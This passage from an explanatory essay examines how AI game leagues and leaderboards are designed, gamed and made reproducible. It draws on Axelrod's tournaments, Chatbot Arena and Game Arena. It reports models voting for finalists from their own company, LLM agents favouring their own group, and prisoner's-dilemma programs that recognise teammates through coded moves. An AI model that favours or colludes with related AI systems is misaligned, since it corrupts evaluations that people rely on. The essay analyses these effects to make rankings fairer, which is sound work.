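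CATArena also has two tasks without direct opponents, in which agents try to make algorithms or existing software run faster. Agents can't improve at these by countering a rival, though they can by copying one. For the games, organisers could keep some programs secret and test every version against them, much as the Core War experiments tested their champions against human-written programs.

### Testing against unseen opponents

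Lanctot and colleagues used the rock-paper-scissors benchmark to test directly whether learning to exploit some opponents helps against others. An agent trained with IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method, won about 220 points per match when it trained and played against all 43 programs. They then trained agents against 33 programs and tested them against the other ten, repeating this with 50 different splits. The agents won 120 to 130 points per match against the unseen programs.

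A little over half of the gain carried over. That is much better than the 16 points per match of the best IMPALA agent trained only against another of its own kind. The agents therefore learned something more general from exploiting a varied set of opponents. But the unseen programs came from the same contests and often used related methods, so these results may overstate how well the agents would do against opponents of a completely new kind.

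Lanctot and colleagues' best agent, PopRL, trained partly against the 43 programs and partly against another copy of itself. It won 258 points per match, slightly more than Iocaine Powder, and its worst loss was only 11 points. However, the comparison favours PopRL, because it had trained against every program they tested it against, whereas Iocaine Powder's author wrote that program without knowing what the other entrants would submit.

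They also tested the Chinchilla language models, which had no special training for the game. Each model received a short description of the task and the moves so far, and predicted the opponent's next move. The software then played whatever would beat that move.

| Chinchilla model size | Average points per match | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 110 | 323 |
| 1 billion | 177 | 175 |
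| 7 billion | 199 | 165 |
| 70 billion | 201 | 46 |

The largest model won more against unseen programs than the reinforcement-learning agents did, which is good evidence that a language model can exploit opponents it hasn't trained against. The two largest models had almost equal average winnings, but the smaller of the two, with 7 billion parameters, was much easier to exploit. Ranking them by average winnings would have hidden most of the benefit of the larger model.

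In Game Arena's poker league, language models can also adapt to an opponent during play, but a model's total profit reflects both this adaptation and its general poker skill. Organisers could measure adaptation separately by hiding the record of earlier hands in some matches, or by comparing a model's profit at the start and end of each block of hands.

### When exploiting opponents is a skill

Exploiting an opponent's mistakes is a skill. Billings distinguished between "optimal" play, which can't lose on average, and "maximal" play, which takes risks to win as much as possible. Negotiators and traders deal with people who make mistakes, so people usually want them to play closer to the maximal style. A league that rewarded only low exploitability would rank uniformly random play first in rock-paper-scissors, even though it only breaks even on average against predictable opponents.

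Before the results were in, Randolph Jones argued in the online discussion of the first contest that the winner would simply be "luckiest in choosing a strategy that is effective against the other AIs". Billings replied that the strongest programs were objectively stronger and that the exact field would have little effect. David desJardins asked why Billings had added weak programs if the field didn't matter.

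The later benchmark supports Billings about the top two. Greenberg's worst average loss was only four points in 1,000 rounds, so it would at least roughly break even in any league drawn from these programs. But Jones was also partly right. Only five programs did worse than Greenberg against every opponent. Each of the other 37 did at least as well as Greenberg against some opponent, and could catch up with it in a league with enough copies of that opponent. The choice of opponents also mattered a great deal for programs such as Russrocker4, whose results varied widely from one opponent to another.

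A league is a good test of whether a player can exploit opponents when it has to work out their weaknesses during the match. The rock-paper-scissors contests encouraged this by hiding opponents' identities and giving programs 1,000 rounds to find patterns. Opponents also need to vary so that one prepared trick can't decide the ranking. If a player's fixed strategy happens to work against several entrants, its high score is mostly luck. If its developer tuned it against those entrants beforehand, the score reflects that preparation more than the player's ability to adapt.

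Luck also affects the matches. Two random players typically finish about 26 points apart after 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and poker is much more variable. In the 2017 poker competition, the organisers could separate first and second place by total bankroll with only about 65% confidence, according to *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*. A year earlier, in *ACPC 2016*, Waugh (2016) withdrew the runoff results because the extra matches between the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards. The organisers could fix these problems by dealing new cards and playing more hands, but more hands against the same entrants wouldn't show whether a program had been lucky in its opponents.

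## How the choice of entrants decides the winner

Organisers decide who may enter a league, and developers decide which programs or models to send. Either decision can determine who wins. A developer can also exploit the entry rules by sending extra entrants to help its best one, or by testing many versions and publishing only the highest score.

### Why tit-for-tat won

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Fourteen programs, plus one that chose at random, played 200-round matches against each other and against copies of themselves, and the program with the highest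 total score won.

The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod attributed its success to general qualities, such as never defecting first and forgiving quickly, and many later writers treated the strategy as good advice for real conflicts.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) argues that tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's tournament depended heavily on the tournament's design. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won. Its win also depended on which programs entered. The top eight all avoided defecting first and scored about 600 points against each other, so their ranking depended mainly on their scores against two weaker programs, Graaskamp and Downing, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat was the only one of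 the eight that did well against both, scoring 597 points against each.

Each match was separate, so we can remove programs from the published score table and recalculate the averages. The table shows three of the top eight, with ranks in brackets.

| Program | Full field | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504.5 (1) | 497.9 (2) | 497.9 (2) | 490.3 (8) |
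| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 (2) | 514.1 (1) | 493.3 (6) | 507.4 (3) |
| Nydegger | 485.9 (3) | 489.6 (5) | 509.3 (1) | 515.2 (1) |

Tit-for-tat would have lost if either kingmaker had stayed out, and without both it would have come last among the top eight.

Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 24.8% for the program listed as S&R. This is good evidence that the format mattered but weaker evidence that those two programs were better. Each beat tit-for-tat 600 to 595, exactly the score produced by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two, a strategy that works only if the program knows when the match will end.

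### Later fields

Tit-for-tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs and hid the length of the matches. But its first win had helped to create a field that suited it. The entrants had read about the first tournament, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of them wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it.

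Knight and colleagues got the surviving code to run again and added programs from a modern library. With one to four newcomers, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, so its victory didn't depend on one strong rival happening to be absent. But in a field of 272, the original programs plus 209 newer ones, the best original entry, which was not tit-for-tat, came 16th. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a similar tournament with 176 strategies, which tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions.

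The new leaders also benefited from the choice of entrants. Computer search had produced 11 of the top 16 programs in the field of 272. The search probably used opponents from the same library, so some of these programs' lead may come from overfitting to those opponents.

### Programs that recognised each other

In 2004, organisers held a new contest to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work and invited people to enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the team's programs worked together.

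The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began every match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. One program in each team was the leader and had its own password, and the others were ordinary members.

When a member recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points per round and the member got none. Two ordinary members cooperated with each other. A member always defected against anyone else, which held most outsiders to about 1 point per round. A leader that met an outsider played tit-for-tat after the password.

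Members also kept checking that a supposed teammate behaved as expected, in case an outsider had produced the password by chance. Some matches included noise, where the software occasionally reversed a player's move, so the team used an error-correcting code to recognise a slightly garbled password. A longer password was more reliable, but players lost more points sending it.

Southampton took the top three places under the standard rules. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, reports that the winner scored 117,057 points and the best program not entered by Southampton scored 100,611. Rogers and colleagues had entered four teams of 28, so each leader had 27 members to help it. In 200-round matches, those members could together give their leader almost 27,000 points while holding an outsider to about 5,400. That difference is larger than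 the winner's lead of 16,446 points.

Rogers and colleagues showed the effect more directly in a controlled experiment. They added small teams to a field of 18 other programs, including ordinary tit-for-tat. Each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The scores are averages per round.

| Team size, including leader | Leader | Ordinary tit-for-tat | Best program outside the team | Tournaments won by the team |
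|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.207 | 2.347 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.168 | 2.298 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.133 | 2.256 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.103 | 2.218 | 96% |

The leader and ordinary tit-for-tat used the same strategy against outsiders, yet with four helpers the leader scored 22% more.

*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) quotes a complaint that the Southampton method "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma", in which the prisoners can't communicate. The method didn't break the contest's rules, but the result is very weak evidence of how well the winner would do without its team.

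### Votes for models from the same company

Related entrants can also help each other without planning to. In Agent Island, a *Survivor*-style game in which eliminated players choose the winner, Murphy looked at final votes where the two finalists came from different companies. Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8).

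| Finalist's company | Extra support from the same company's models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only the OpenAI result is clearly different from zero. The Google and xAI estimates are fairly large but too uncertain to establish a preference.

The players had anonymous names, so voters couldn't identify models from their own company by name. Voters may have recognised a familiar writing style, or models with similar training may find the same arguments convincing. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, but under either one the result depends on who is voting.

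Suppose two finalists are otherwise equally likely to get each of the five votes. If one finalist and one voter are both OpenAI models, the voter's 15.7-point preference for the OpenAI finalist raises that finalist's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. With three such voters, the chance rises to about 67%. OpenAI supplied 11 of the league's 49 models, so its finalists often had a chance of meeting a related voter.

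Agent Island's rating gives each model a single strength, regardless of which companies made the other players. Murphy acknowledges that the voting results "call into question the model we use for scoring". But the voting results probably don't explain GPT-5.5's first place. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while an average player would win one in seven. A preference in the final vote also helps only a model that has already survived five eliminations. The order of closely rated models is more doubtful.

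### How the best of several equal entrants looks better than it is

A developer can gain from extra entries even if the entries never help each other, because every measured rating contains some luck. If a developer enters several equally good versions and reports only the highest rating, that rating will usually belong to the luckiest version.

For two equal entrants whose ratings have independent, normally distributed errors, the higher rating will on average be too high by 0.56 standard errors. The figure is 1.54 for ten entrants and 2.25 for fifty. To convert this to Elo points, suppose each version plays $N$ games without draws against evenly matched opponents whose ratings we already know well. The standard error is then about

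$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This comes to 11 points after 1,000 games and 6.3 points after 3,000. The table shows how much, on average, the best rating would exceed the versions' true rating.

| Equal versions tested | After 1,000 games each | After 3,000 games each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
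| 50 | 25 | 14 |

The effect is larger in leagues with fewer games. Each model in Game Arena's chess league played 400 games, which gives a standard error of at least 17 points. The best of ten identical entries would appear about 27 points stronger than it is, which is almost as large as the gap between the two leading Gemini models.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The argument about this kind of selection has centred on Chatbot Arena. Users of the site submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The models compete against each other, as in a league, but people decide the winner instead of a game's rules. The site converts the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings, and selection affects those in the same way.

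*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions of their models on the site without publishing all the scores. It identified 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports submitting the same model to LMArena twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality. That's correct, but chance still ranked one copy several places above the other.

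The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported from a simulation that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they gave about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the scores varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 points, so LMArena's figure is much more plausible if the versions are equally good.

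But developers usually test versions that differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. LMArena considers such testing useful because it helps developers find their best model. It also says that new votes soon remove the selection bias, and it planned to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had arrived.

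New votes remove luck but not overfitting, because a version chosen for its appeal to these voters will go on appealing to them. For example, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the Arena was an experimental one, customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to add the public version. More votes on the experimental version would have measured its appeal more precisely without showing how good the public version was.

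Entering extra versions also brings in more training data. In Singh and colleagues' tests, going from one version to three raised their share of the collected prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, so the gain on the live site could be quite different.

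### Limits on entries

Singh and colleagues recommend allowing each developer at most three private versions at a time and publishing every score. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, luck adds an average of 22 points to the best score. A limit of three versions in total would cut that gain to 9 points. The recommended limit is weaker because a developer can test three more versions the following month.

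If every score is published, readers can see how many attempts a developer made, but the developer can still benefit from the extra attempts. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that entering public copies can help a developer under Bradley-Terry ratings, because each copy is another chance to come first. This problem is separate from the earlier one of clones changing how often each style of play appears, and it occurs even when the Bradley-Terry model describes every matchup correctly.

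Their solution is to make developers rank their own models in advance. If the measured ratings contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their ratings. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1052 and the second scores 1069, both get 1052, so the lucky second copy gains nothing. The rule reduces the benefit of entering copies but doesn't eliminate it, and it works best when developers know which of their models is better. It doesn't address overfitting to the voters.

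Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 30, 2026, still lets developers test multiple unreleased versions and states no maximum. Scores from such tests remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If a model gets a score before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

Entry limits can't stop developers from testing privately. Anyone can run an open-source league such as ZeroSumEval on their own, try hundreds of versions against public models, and officially enter only one. The official games would be new, so luck in the private tests wouldn't carry over into the rating, but the version might still be overfit to those opponents.

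Limits on entries also did little to stop teams in the prisoner's dilemma. The 2005 contest allowed each institution 20 programs, and Southampton still won the league that included noise. Slany and Kienreich won the standard league with a leader and 20 helpers. They also entered programs under an invented name, Constantin Ionescu, and one of these came fifth, apparently without the organisers noticing the connection. False names would be harder to use with well-known commercial models, but a contest that accepts programs from the public needs to check who sent them.

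Removing the weakest entrants after each round can defeat a team whose members sacrifice themselves for a leader. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) says that when success determines which programs survive, these helpers soon die out and leave their leader without support. But Rogers and colleagues found that removal fails when moves are noisy, because team members gain more by cooperating reliably with each other than they lose to their leader. When the researchers repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total score so far, teams of three or more won every tournament.

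### Anonymous names and declared relationships

Anonymous names help when players would otherwise respond to a label. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into two cooperative games. The agents grouped themselves by model-family name in all 24 experiments where they could see each other's labels, even when the researchers had shuffled the names, and in none of the 12 experiments without labels.

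Entrants' names also need to change between games. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents kept favouring their own group after the researchers hid the group labels, because they remembered which individuals belonged to it. When the candidates got new random names, the favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models.

Hiding names isn't always enough, since models in Agent Island played under anonymous names and still favoured models from their own company. Anonymous names wouldn't have stopped the Southampton programs either, because they identified each other by their moves. Organisers could also avoid putting related models in the same game, or at least exclude any voter that comes from the same company as just one of the finalists.

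If developers declare which entries are related, organisers can also exclude games between them from the ratings. That would have removed the points that Southampton's members gave their leader, but the members could still have lowered other programs' scores by always defecting against them. Giving each developer's entries the same total weight would also limit this damage.

Undeclared relationships are much harder to find. After the 2005 league that allowed only one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich suspected that two low-scoring programs were helping the winner. They then found that the same programs seemed to help Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which had come second and had no arrangement with anyone, so the apparent cooperation was probably an accident. They also proved that no general procedure can determine from programs' code whether the programs are colluding.

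## Whether the same tournament gives the same ranking twice

A league's ranking can change even when nobody tries to influence it. The same models might finish in a different order in a second run because of luck. New entrants, a new harness or a new rating rule might also change the order of the existing models. Outsiders may be unable to check a ranking because some of the models are no longer available.

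### How many games separate two players

Suppose A wins a share $p$ of its games against B in the long run, with no draws. Over $n$ games, A's measured win rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If $p$ is 55% and the two play 40 games, as each pair did in Game Arena's first chess league, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, which is more than the five points by which $p$ exceeds 50%. A will finish ahead in about 68% of such matches, level in 10% and behind in 21%.

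The table shows roughly how many games it takes to do better. A "clear result" means the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate lies entirely above 50%.

| A's true win rate | Rating gap | Games for a 95% chance that A finishes ahead | Games for an 80% chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 6,800 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 270 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 65 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 15 | 47 |

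Halving A's lead roughly quadruples the number of games needed. A league can use fewer direct games than this because results against other opponents also affect the ratings, but this helps reliably only when the results are close to additive.

### Knockouts and round-robins

In a knockout, the loser of a match leaves the tournament. Suppose one of eight players beats each of the others in 55% of games, and the others are equally strong. If every match is a single game, the best player wins the knockout 17% of the time, barely more than the 12.5% expected by luck. With 40 games per match and a coin toss after a tie, the best player's chance rises to about 40%. In a round-robin with 40 games per pairing, it is about 65%.

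Several studies covered by the review *Tournament design* (2024) also found that round-robins usually pick the best player more often, partly because they involve more games. Eight players have 28 pairings in a round-robin but only seven matches in a knockout. If this knockout used the same 1,120 games, with 160 in each match, the best player would win about 72% of the time, slightly more often than in the round-robin. *A simulation comparison of tournament designs for the World Men's Handball Championships* (2018) likewise found that a round-robin gave the best teams the highest chance of winning but needed many matches.

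*The efficacy of tournament designs* (2021) judges a format by how well it gets the whole order right, which is harder than picking a winner. A knockout gives almost no information about the order of the players who lose in the first round, and the two best players may meet in that round. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore use brackets for publicity but base all their analyses on the full round-robin.

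### Running the same games again

*Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) uses a social game in which one player, the spy, doesn't know a secret that the others share and tries to hide this. To check consistency, the organisers ran the same 598 games three times on Egyptian food, their hardest topic. The same side won all three times in 62% of games, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would give.

The ratings were much more stable than the individual games. Their standard deviation was 161 points between models but only 25 between runs. Models changed places only when their confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the luck in single games averages out over a league, so unpredictable games can still produce a fairly repeatable ranking.

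Agreement also depends on how far apart the models' ratings are. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 models wrote programming puzzles for each other. Each puzzle is a Python function, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return "true". Henniger and Poesia estimated the ranking's stability by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and refitting the ratings. The top two models kept their places in 97% of the samples, but the same three models filled the top three places in only 61%. The leader was about 300 points ahead of the second model, while the third and fourth were 26 points apart.

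Guo and colleagues report "top-k consistency" of 70.7% for their league of eight models and call its rankings highly stable. The figure is the average overlap between the top-four sets from five runs, all in mathematics. Two runs that share three of their top four models, for example, overlap by 75%. Two random sets of four would overlap by 50% on average, so 70.7% is only about 21 points above chance. Agreement on first place alone was 43%.

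These figures may understate how stable the final rankings were, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.14 points out of 6, and second-place DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.19. Both scores had a standard deviation below 0.4 between runs, so Gemini should have come first in nearly all of them. Five final rankings form only ten pairs, so agreement on first place would have to be a multiple of 10%. The calculation probably compared smaller parts of each run, such as the rankings for single questions.

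Scores on fixed problem sets can also vary between runs. *When Elo Lies* (2026) tested models three times on the same problems from eight Codeforces programming contests and converted the results to Elo ratings. MiniMax-M2 scored 1832, 1503 and 1483, while Kimi K2's scores stayed within 30 points of each other. So a single run can be misleading in either format.

### Match order and two votes

Even the same set of results can produce different Elo ratings if the games are played in a different order. Suppose two players start at 1400 and each wins one game. In a common version of Elo, the first winner gains 8 points and leads 1408 to 1392. That player is now a slight favourite, so losing the second game lowers their rating by 8.4 points. The winner of the second game finishes ahead, 1400.4 to 1399.6, though the players have identical records.

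In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) shuffled the order of 1,000 simulated games to test how much it affects the ratings. When one model won about half of the games, the order often decided which model was rated higher, but the ratings were stable when it won 60% or more. Order mattered more when each game could move the ratings further. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders largely removed the effect.

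But shuffling doesn't add new results. A model with a true win rate of 51% has about a one-in-four chance of losing more than half of 1,000 games, and averaging over different orders can't correct for that.

Bradley-Terry ratings don't depend on the order of the results. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) therefore uses both Elo-style and Bradley-Terry ratings for a site where people compare AI agents that operate a computer. The Elo-style rating updates after each vote, but the official leaderboard comes from regular Bradley-Terry refits. A refit can also leave out votes that the organisers later reject, which isn't easy with a running total.

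A Bradley-Terry ranking can still depend on very few results. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. The version that moved up had lost those two votes to much smaller models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because when the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent.

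This result shows that the two versions were too close for their order to mean much. It doesn't mean that a typical repeat would have a different leader, because the researchers picked these two votes for their effect. Removing results at random usually changes a ranking far less. When Guo and colleagues kept only 30% of their comparisons, the rank correlation with the full ranking was 1.00 in mathematics and 0.93 in programming.

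### Game Arena's adaptive scheduler

By November 2026, Game Arena had grown to 39 models and ten games: five board games, including chess and checkers; three two-player games with hidden information, including poker; and two team games. A full round-robin was too expensive at that size, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler used to choose which models play each other. The results cover 147,015 episodes, each one game or, in poker, a block of 100 hands.

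The scheduler starts with a maximum number of episodes for each pair of models. This is 40 in most games, 80 in two and 200 in poker, split equally between the two seating orders. About every four minutes, it refits Bradley-Terry ratings for each game and calculates its confidence that the higher-rated model in each pair really is the stronger one:

$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{|R_A - R_B|}{s}\right)$$

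Here $s$ is the standard error of the difference between the two ratings, and $\Phi$ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of two standard errors gives about 98%.

If $q$ is 95% or less, the pair keeps its full allowance of episodes, $T$. Above 95%, the scheduler reduces the allowance to

$$T\left(1 - \left(\frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}\right)^3\right)$$

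For poker, $T$ is 100 blocks of hands in each seating order. The allowance falls to 78 blocks when $q$ is 98%, to 48 when $q$ is 99%, and to zero as $q$ reaches 100%. It rises again if later results make the models' order less certain. A new model starts with the full allowance against every available opponent.

The scheduler therefore concentrates on close pairings. Models within 40 rating points of each other used 96% of their allowance, while those at least 500 points apart used 16%. Overall, the league played 61.7% fewer episodes than if every scheduled pair had used its full allowance, which cut the cost from about $3.81 million to $1.44 million. The saving is somewhat overstated because the scheduler counted each team game as four separate results, which made its estimates look certain too early. In the other eight games, the saving was 61.9%.

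### The scheduler against a full chess round-robin

Plomecka and colleagues could check the scheduler against a complete set of real games only in chess, using an earlier tournament with 18 models and 6,120 games. They ran the scheduler on these records 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games each time. On average, it used 1,462 games and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. The scheduler found the same top five models in every trial, while the even spread did so in only 54.5%.

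The scheduler did worse on first place. The full tournament put the top two models only 6.7 points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67, so their true order is unknown. The scheduler reversed their order in 77.5% of the trials, compared with 47% for the even spread. Chance alone would probably give a figure closer to 50%. The scheduler probably favoured one of the two by changing how often each model met particular opponents, which matters when results aren't additive.

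Plomecka and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated removing each model from the ten-game league and adding it back. The three best models ended up 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. The simulated scheduler had stopped their most lopsided pairings after a couple of games, so close matches counted for more.

They also ran simulations in which the players' true strengths were known. With 40 models, the scheduler put 97.7% of pairs in the right order using a quarter of the games, while a full round-robin got 98.6% right. But the simulated players followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the test couldn't reveal errors that arise when real models deviate from it.

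### Sixteen new models

Game Arena's ten-game ranking gives each model a single Bradley-Terry rating and gives each game the same total weight. It began with 23 models, and 16 more joined later. Fifteen of the original models and their harnesses did not change, so their results show how much adding new models alone changes a ranking.

The order of the 15 models barely changed. Of their 105 pairs, 103 kept the same order and two reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed GPT-5.6 Sol, and o3 passed Grok 4.5. The models in each of these pairs had been within 12 points of each other, and no model moved more than one place. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 0.96.

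This is good evidence that adding the new models didn't disrupt the ranking, but much weaker evidence that a fresh run would reproduce it. About 93% of the episodes between the 15 models came from the original data, so any lucky results in that data counted in both rankings.

The gaps between models were less stable than their order. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 to 284, and the 95% intervals, 302 to 319 and 277 to 290, don't overlap. The model hadn't changed, and the scale was fixed so that the average rating of the 15 models stayed the same. Plomecka and colleagues accept that all their ratings depend on which models and games are included.

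### A new harness and other rating rules

Changing the harness had a much larger effect than adding models. The other eight original models replayed their games with an updated harness, and all eight gained points, 66 on average. No unchanged model moved by more than 27 points. When the eight are included, 34 of 253 pairs of models changed order.

The table compares these changes with two checks that Plomecka and colleagues made on the rating method.

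| Change | Models compared | Kendall's tau | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen new models, for models with an unchanged harness | 15 | 0.96 | 1 place |
| Sixteen new models, including models with an updated harness | 23 | 0.73 | 8 places |
| Using only models that had played all ten games | 26 | 0.97 | 2 places |
| Six other ways of combining the games | 39 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 5 places |

The same four models ranked highest under all but one of the other ways of combining games, which included weighting every pairing equally, averaging each model's win rates, and averaging its ranks. Those four also stayed on top when any single game was left out, with tau between 0.93 and 0.97.

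Small changes in method matter more in the middle of the table. Only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models have clearly different ratings. A move of three or four places in the middle may result only from the choice between two reasonable ways of averaging.

A model's settings can matter as much as its harness. In the league run by Henniger and Poesia, GPT-5.5 came second at its highest reasoning level and 14th at a low one. The share of valid puzzles it solved fell only from 98% to 89%, but the share of its own puzzles that beat an opponent fell from 38% to 10%. A repeat run with the same model at a different reasoning level would therefore be a different tournament.

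### Stable overall, different by game

In the first Game Arena study, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at both chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten at poker. The poker result was probably not just bad luck, because the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did much worse at poker than at chess. It ranked seventh of 39 at chess and 27th of 28 at poker among the models that Plomecka and colleagues tested.

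The contrast was even larger for the overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, which came first in six of its nine games and second in two. It came last of 39 in the other, Dots and Boxes, in which players draw lines between dots and claim the squares they complete. It used more than twice as many tokens per turn in that game as any other model, so a limit on time or length may have contributed, but this can't be determined from the published ratings.

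The ten-game ranking assumes that one number can describe a model's strength in every game, so it can't show such a failure. Game Arena also publishes skill profiles, based on experts' ratings of what each game requires. These profiles hid the failure too, because they average over several games. They put Gemini 4 Carbon at the top end of all six skills, including spatial reasoning, although the experts had rated Dots and Boxes as highly spatial.

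Two models with almost equal overall ratings can also be good at different games, so someone choosing between them would learn much more from their results in each game than from the gap in their ratings. In the original group of 23, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243. Opus won 54 of their 68 games across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, while Sol won 13. But Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches.

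Organisers can check whether such differences are real by comparing them with the noise in each game's ranking. *SocialGym* (2026) did this for groups of social games. It split each group's results at random into two halves, ranked the models on each half, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. Because each half has only half the data, a standard formula is needed to estimate the reliability of the full ranking. For example, a correlation of 0.80 between the halves gives an estimated reliability of 0.89.

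Because of noise, even two measures of exactly the same skill won't correlate perfectly. If noise were the only source of disagreement, the ranking for bluffing games would have had a correlation of about 0.95 with the overall ranking, but the actual correlation was far lower. The rankings for economic games and for games where players move simultaneously also differed from the overall ranking by much more than noise could explain.

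A combined ranking therefore depends partly on which games it includes. The top three models in Game Arena's overall table have no poker results because the poker data ends earlier than the data for the other games. Excluding models with missing games hardly changed the order of the others, but this doesn't show how the top three would have done at poker.

### Repeating a league after models retire

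Outsiders can recalculate a league's ratings if the organisers publish every game, as Game Arena did in its first study. That would reveal a mistake in the formula or a double-counted result, but someone has to run the models again to find out whether they would finish in the same order.

This becomes harder as developers withdraw models. Game Arena stopped scheduling six models in early October 2026, before several of the strongest newcomers arrived. As a result, 293 of the 6,972 possible combinations of a pairing and a game were never played. For example, o3 never played Gemini 4 Carbon in any game, so the ranking compares them only through their results against other models. An outsider can run the missing games only while the developer still offers the older model.

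Tournaments can also be too expensive to repeat. Game Arena's ten-game results cost about $1.44 million in model use at standard prices, and poker accounted for almost three quarters of that. Henniger and Poesia's 18-model tournament cost about $2,400, which many more research groups could afford. Leagues could include some models with downloadable weights, since anyone can keep a copy and run the same version years later.

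### A repeatable ranking of the wrong thing

More games reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct an error that affects every game in the same way. Before Game Arena updated its harness, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 46, with a 95% interval of 36 to 56, and ranked 21st of 23. After the update, it had a rating of 147 and ranked 13th among the same models. The first interval may have shown how much the rating would vary in another run with the old harness, but more games would only have narrowed it around a rating that seems to have depended heavily on that harness.

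Training on a league's games can cause the same problem. The small model that won the MindGames competition after training on the competition's three games might well win every rerun, even if its skill is narrow.

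## Checking a league against something outside it

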